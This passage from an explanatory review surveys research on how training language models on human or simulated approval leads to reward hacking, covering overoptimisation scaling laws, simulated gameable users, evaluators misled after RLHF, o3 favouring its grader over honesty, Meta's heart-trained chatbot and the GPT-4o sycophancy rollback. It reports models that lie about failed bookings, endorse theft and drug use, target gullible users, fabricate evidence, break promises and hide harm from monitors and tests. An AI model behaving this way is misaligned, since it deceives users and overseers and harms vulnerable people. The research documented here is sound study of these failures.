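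Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups each choosing one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. A group of 100 white Americans tended to choose slightly better for the US population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but worse for non-white Americans. Even the most popular model among US participants was their first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

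Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used a fixed set of questions to survey 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers leaned towards contrasting values, either traditional and secular or security and self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

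People within each country differed widely, but the five countries had similar distributions, so training a separate model for each country would leave most of this disagreement unresolved. The two value scales do separate countries in the worldwide survey they come from. The researchers suggest that the scales did not do so here because the requests were everyday and non-political.

The survey also suggests that ordinary rating data understate disagreement. When the researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, the English answers were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. In 60 to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that leaned towards tradition or none that leaned towards security, so raters choosing among them could not show a preference for the missing kind. In a test with GPT-4o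 as the rater, training on ordinary sets of answers barely moved a model towards any of the four values. Training moved the model further when the sets came from asking one model to write four deliberately different answers.

The team used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, compared with only one per prompt in PRISM, researchers can measure disagreement about identical responses.

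### Variation within one rater

People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

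Less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap may be arithmetical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study did not measure tiredness or mood, so whether either played a part is unknown.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, address this question directly but offer a hypothesis and a method, with no data from raters. They propose that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see violent and abusive material. Under their method, a developer would check whether a rater's choices drift during long sessions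 or after many distressing prompts. Their planned pilot study would compare only the outputs of three versions of an open model, so it could not show that raters' condition caused any difference.

Their formal argument shows why such an effect would matter. Suppose raters would otherwise split evenly between two responses, but 20% of ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating one. That response then wins 53% of comparisons, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions only makes the 53% estimate more precise. With τ at 0.25, a policy that previously gave the two responses equally often would then give the validating one 62% of the time. If strain moved raters in random directions, the effect would average out.

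### What happens to a minority group

A consistent minority preference also remains as more data is collected, but the reward model may learn to score against it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed this first with GPT-2, a small language model, and simulated ratings of film reviews. The majority group, with 80% of the ratings, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

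A larger experiment used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of users with different preferences. With groups of equal size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing. Judged by the minority's preferences, the policy trained on this reward model's scores beat the model it started from in only 45% of comparisons.

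Chakraborty and colleagues' proposed remedy sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy for whichever group is currently worst off. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60% for the second. Ordinary training on equal groups achieved 56% and 52%. This is the fairest baseline because the new method also appears to have been trained on equal groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so the eight-point gain for the second group amounts to about four prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that the method serves a minority less well as its share of the raters shrinks.

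### Training on the full range of ratings

A developer can also train a reward model to predict the whole spread of ratings, as distributional preference learning does, instead of sorting raters into groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often reward models ranked a random contested pair of responses as more divisive than a random agreed pair, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40 to 49%. A model that predicted a mean and a spread, trained on every rater's label and the strength of each preference, scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. An older version of the method, which used only the direction of each preference, scored 55% and 57%. Real disagreement therefore seems harder to detect than the conflicting instructions on which researchers first tested the idea.

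A single mean and spread may also describe raters' disagreement poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that HelpSteer2 ratings often form separate clusters, with some people scoring a response high and others low. Its reward model can predict a distribution of ratings with several peaks, and its predictions reflected the structure of people's disagreement.

Evidence from outside language models also favours keeping every label. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), image classifiers trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for those trained on majority votes. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. These studies tested predictions, and better predictions of disagreement do not guarantee a policy that games its ratings less.

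### Does disagreement cause more gaming?

The link between disagreement and gaming is still mostly theoretical. A policy that serves the majority's honest preference is not gaming its ratings, even if it serves the minority badly. Disagreement could make gaming easier if it causes the reward model to give confident scores based on little evidence, which a policy could exploit.

The nearest direct test is in Singha (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which presents a method that gives a reward less weight when annotators vary or when several value estimates conflict. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but in simulated decision and movement tasks, not in language models. Because it combines both kinds of uncertainty, that figure does not isolate the effect of disagreement between people. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026)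 describes earlier experiments in which cautiously combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially when labels were noisy. This suggests that noise contributes to the problem, but random noise is different from a lasting difference in values. Some failures also persisted because all the reward models shared them.

Ratings also don't show that flattery always works best on divisive subjects. In the US part of Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at claims that a language model had labelled as contested. The more agreeable response had a five-point advantage on moral and interpersonal claims but a fourteen-point disadvantage on claims about the user's own character or abilities. However, the label describes the claim, and the raters who compared a given pair of responses may all have agreed. A direct test would be to train one version of a model on contested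 ratings and another on uncontested ratings, then compare how far each version's ratings rose without its answers improving.

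## Experiments that train models to win approval

Researchers have trained models on approval and separately measured the true quality of their outputs, to test whether the models learn the flattery and confident errors that raters reward. Some teams chose tasks with known answers, and others used another model as a proxy for the truth.

### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues ran an early and influential experiment at OpenAI in 2022. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built from human comparisons, and treated its scores as the true value. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against them, and scored the results with the gold model.

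The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly true value improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce that improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For instance, if choosing among 19 drafts gave the best result, choosing among about 8,100 would give answers no better than a single random draft. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000.

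Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this. They expected fresh labels to help more. If training covers the same distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts a final gold score higher by β × d × log k, but they did not test this.

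Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and again found that true performance rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a question the 2022 experiment had left open. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M).

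Improvement grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. At that rate, repeating the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well, which would lower that total to 150 million. The trend held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They conclude that a developer should let the permitted KL divergence grow with log M, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks overoptimisation. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy or use human preferences.

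In all these gold-model experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition. A policy can exploit a smaller reward model's mistakes, but it cannot flatter or deceive the gold model into giving a wrong label. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work.

### Simulated users with human weaknesses

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, in four kinds of conversation. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers deliberately gave these simulated raters weaknesses. After each round, they labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels with KTO. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

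| Conversation | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge, such as theft or drug use, and wants support | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, which always fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
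| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the risks so that the user tries it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

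The booking conversations are a case of partial observability, since the user never sees the failed command. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the user should go, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

### Targeting 2% of users

In those runs every user rewarded harmful replies, which is plausible for hidden booking errors but not for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others who gave good ratings to sound advice. Notes in each conversation described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else appropriately.

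Training only on the highest-rated conversations may give such a small group more influence. If a developer keeps the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations, and the gameable 2% of users give the highest ratings, those users supply nearly a third of the approved examples.

In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the model learned to target them without the word "gullible" to identify them. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned even faster than it had with "gullible" as the cue. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

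The researchers expect these last figures to depend on how common gameable users are. If such users are rare and the model has no early cue to identify them, a harmful reply will usually reach someone who dislikes it. Targeting 2% of users therefore probably requires a good cue, but a product that remembers past conversations has many.

### Safety tests and attempted fixes

Standard safety tests missed most of this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two of the sycophancy tests published by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, and a test for toxic text. Training often had little or no effect on the scores, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions don't include notes about a gullible user, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

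The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This had little effect on the model's behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

Their other approach was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using vetoed replies as negative examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, a veto could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

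The vetoes failed in two ways. In booking assistance and action advice, GPT-4o-mini let many subtly harmful conversations through, even though its instructions explained that users could not see booking errors. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. If slightly worse replies consistently earn slightly better ratings, that pattern remains after the worst examples are removed, and a model may extend it to replies much worse than any in its training data.

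Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never involved written reasoning. When notes described a restaurant owner as relying too heavily on the chatbot, the model wrote that a small dose of methamphetamine would help him keep his job, but it warned him against relapse when the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress. Such reasoning may not reflect what caused the reply, but a monitor checking only for openly bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

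### How far to trust simulated users

One objection is that the researchers designed the simulated users to have the weakness. A language model instructed to play someone who wants approval for stealing will reward approval for stealing. The booking system failed every time, and risky choices in the action-advice conversations led to good experiences more often than they do in real life. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points.

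They reply that their argument needs only a few real users to behave this way. That is a fair defence of the main result, which is that a model will learn to give harmful replies to users who reward them if it can recognise those users. Claude.ai users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that confirmed false beliefs, which suggests that some such users exist. But this doesn't show that 2% is a realistic share, or that a commercial system would learn the behaviour as quickly.

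Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be in a product. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas most real users rate nothing. The main experiments also rewarded only approval, while a company may combine it with scores for accuracy and safety. But a company with millions of users would have far more data from the 2% of its users who can be gamed than these experiments did. The researchers did not repeat the study with real users because of the cost and because it would be unethical to encourage someone's addiction to see how they rate the response.

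### Real evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge a model's work on two lower-stakes tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

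The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they watched how people check code. Because people wrote two or three simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

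Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
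|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. After training with the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

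Wen and colleagues found that at least 71% of evaluators in each case made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers instead trained models on correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

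The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on running tests, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

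The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, since a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. However, that reward agreed with individual evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The Chatbot Arena result is stronger evidence because developers commonly use Chatbot Arena votes, and the people who cast them were not the evaluators whom the model later misled. The model had therefore learned something that worked on people in general, not only on one reward model.

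The time limits also matter, because few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Evaluators were wrong over 40% of the time even before training. More time would probably have helped them, but people who rate chatbots often spend even less. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill.

The researchers also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

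Training for approval can raise chat scores substantially with little change in factual accuracy. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models reason before answering and trained them with a reward model based on human preferences. One version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from an average of 19.4 to 44.0 on three chat benchmarks judged by a language model. Its scores on two tests of factual knowledge barely changed, from 70.6 to 70.0 and from 32.5 to 34.0, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 24.8 to 22.1. The chat gains may reflect better planning and writing, which the other tests don't measure. They aren't evidence that the model knew more, though a developer who tracked only the chat scores might have assumed so.

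### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

A business may care more about whether its message beats a rival's than about a rating. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model drafted competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities who chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

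After training, the models won up to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after the version of training that included comments.

| Type of harm | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
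| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Across both training methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less often false. A model can therefore win an audience without producing more falsehoods, and whether falsehoods rise or fall can depend on how the model behaved before training. Llama's initial rate of false posts was nearly five times Qwen's.

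The paper's headline figures, a 14% rise in deceptive marketing and a 189% rise in social media disinformation, make the effect sound larger than it was because they are relative increases from low starting rates. The 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The Llama run that produced the 6.3-point sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, not 14%.

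El and Zou also checked one result with human participants, who compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training. Participants chose the trained model's pitch as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience, GPT-4o-mini, chose it 55.9% of the time, so it was a reasonable guide to people's taste in sales pitches. They did not run the same check on campaign statements or social media posts, and nobody in the study bought anything or voted.

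### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether training can make a model reward-seeking, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about the grader. They studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader was an automated system that scores code, so the experiment concerns training on scores in general rather than on users' ratings.

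When the grader and the user want the same thing, a model's behaviour doesn't reveal which of them it is trying to please. The researchers therefore used thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to train one copy of the model to believe that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy used single quotation marks more often than the second, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers did the same for two other points of coding style, and also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and invented European laws.

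Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so it had not simply become more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

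Højmark and colleagues then repeated the test with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The documents for one copy of the model described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and a leadership that wanted honesty, while those for the other copy described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
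|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though the same documents told it that the leadership wanted the task finished. A similar gap appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. Good behaviour that depends on what the model thinks the grader wants may not last when the model believes that nobody is grading, or that the grader wants something else.

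The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or leadership. It usually identified the right target, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this result to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader beforehand. A constant bias in the method could exaggerate how much o3 favoured the grader at any one time, but it would not explain why that tendency grew during training.

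The method also detected the effects of training that rewards cheating. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second open model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original. No one has yet run this test on a model before and after training on thumbs-up ratings.

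### Simulated raters and small models

Apart from o3 and the large open models in that study, the policies in these experiments were much smaller than those in current commercial products. A larger model might game ratings less because it knows more correct answers, or more because it is better at arguing and reading its users. The limited evidence on size shows no simple trend. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

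Extrapolating from these experiments is risky. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, which should in theory strengthen the incentive to influence the user. Harm did not increase much, but training was unstable, so a better method might give a different result.

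Simulated raters are useful for testing mechanisms because the experimenter can change one thing, such as the share of gameable users, and hold everything else fixed. They are much less useful for estimating how common a harm will be. Twenty personalities simulated with one model share that model's blind spots, so a trick that works on one may work on most of them. Real audiences are more varied, which could make a single trick less effective and targeting particular users more rewarding.

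Simulated users also don't live with the consequences of what the assistant tells them. In the booking experiment, the conversation ended before the user could discover that they had no ticket. A real customer would complain, and a company that recorded the complaint could train against the lie. The simulation therefore probably overstates the risk from lies that users soon discover. It may be a better guide to harms that people seldom trace back to the assistant, such as a bad decision that it encouraged months earlier.

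None of these experiments repeatedly retrained a model on ratings from its real users while measuring true value separately. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect on people, but their evaluators judged the model only after training had finished. In a product, users would keep rating each new version, and might learn to distrust confident arguments or come to expect constant agreement.

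## Products trained on their users' reactions

A company that trains a live product on its users' reactions doesn't need to simulate raters, and it can watch the same people rate each new version. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each published an account of training a product this way. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, an update to ChatGPT flattered people, and Cursor's coding model learned to avoid work that might lead to a bad score.

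### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because they were correlated with user loyalty. After controlling for how much new users used the chatbot on their first day, those whose share of hearts that day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis can't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because someone who likes the product may both press hearts and come back.

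The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. They also averaged its scores over 10,000 prompts for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta tried those versions on real users. Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the correlation describes how well the score worked before anyone optimised for it.

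In the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the training reward gave to hearts. For all three, the reward gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, as predicted from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to safety. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Weight on hearts: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
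|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 19% to 37%. For the smaller gain of 9.7%, the interval is from under 1% to 19%. That interval is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the smaller gain could be mostly chance.

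The first and last versions differ by 0.25 points in their Bradley-Terry helpfulness scores, which implies that annotators would prefer the version without hearts in roughly 56% of comparisons. Han and colleagues report the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so Meta considered it useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset the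 effect.

### Why goodbyes earned hearts

Users often react with a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A user who is satisfied with the chatbot's help signs off, the chatbot wishes them a good day, and the user hearts that last message. The data didn't show how the same user would have reacted to a different reply at that moment, so the reward model could learn to score farewells highly when the earlier help was the reason for the hearts.

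Once training rewarded farewells, the chatbot could say goodbye at any point in a conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot and it answers that it was nice chatting. In another, the user types gibberish several times and the chatbot says goodbye each time. Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

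Han and colleagues tested whether single labels make worse reward models than comparisons. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better response. But this test leaves out the problem with goodbyes, because keeping a random half of each pair gives every request the same chance of a good label. In live chat, a message of thanks probably attracts hearts whatever the chatbot answers.

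Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If each goodbye earned twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share of messages by two percentage points would add about 2% to the total. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone and from closing conversations without the word "goodbye". Meta reported visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, because only that version repeated its goodbyes, but the rate of goodbyes had already nearly tripled at 0.1.

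In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold model, over-optimised policies exploited errors in the reward model. In Han and colleagues' study, the reward model was fairly accurate. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions trained on hearts, both within the uncertainty of the live results. Users did press the heart more often, while predicted helpfulness fell. Han and colleagues give no retention figures for the three versions, although retention was a reason for choosing hearts. They suspect that cutting conversations short may trade long-term engagement for short-term approval.

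### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT reportedly replied that it had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

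Besides the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights could have such an effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and one and a half points higher on the thumbs signal. Training favours the frank reply until the thumbs signal exceeds 40% of the total weight, and then favours the flattering one. OpenAI has not published the real weights or said what its primary signal measured.

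Users' reactions also influenced which version OpenAI released. Engineers had made many candidates and tried a handful on some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the best-liked one would favour flattery even without thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in the training data. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about choosing models by how many users they keep.

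### Warnings before release

OpenAI also has experts talk to each model before release, and some of them felt this one was slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but nobody recorded it as a test finding. Even so, the newspaper's account suggests that OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post implies.

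None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The test results looked good, and the users who had tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. Complaints began at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That remedy looks less secure given the newspaper's report that users were also more likely to return daily to HH, since daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. A company could easily use daily return in place of long-term satisfaction because it is easy to measure, although the two are not the same.

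The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included the March version, which OpenAI kept because it had improved at science, mathematics and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that continued through the spring and summer.

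### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when users liked the model. It also promised to announce small updates, add sycophancy tests to its release checks and let volunteers try some models early.

The most detailed follow-up is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations similar to real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of responses to about 3%,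 or from 1% to 0.3%.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that penalising flattery when a grader detects it will eventually teach a model to flatter more subtly, though it accepts that less blatant flattery is an improvement for now. OpenAI's figures can't show whether this is happening, because the graders used in testing may miss the same things as the graders used in training. Outside tests are somewhat reassuring. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising an October 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal, cites a study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit lab Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. These studies concern severe cases and provide little evidence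 about everyday overpraise.

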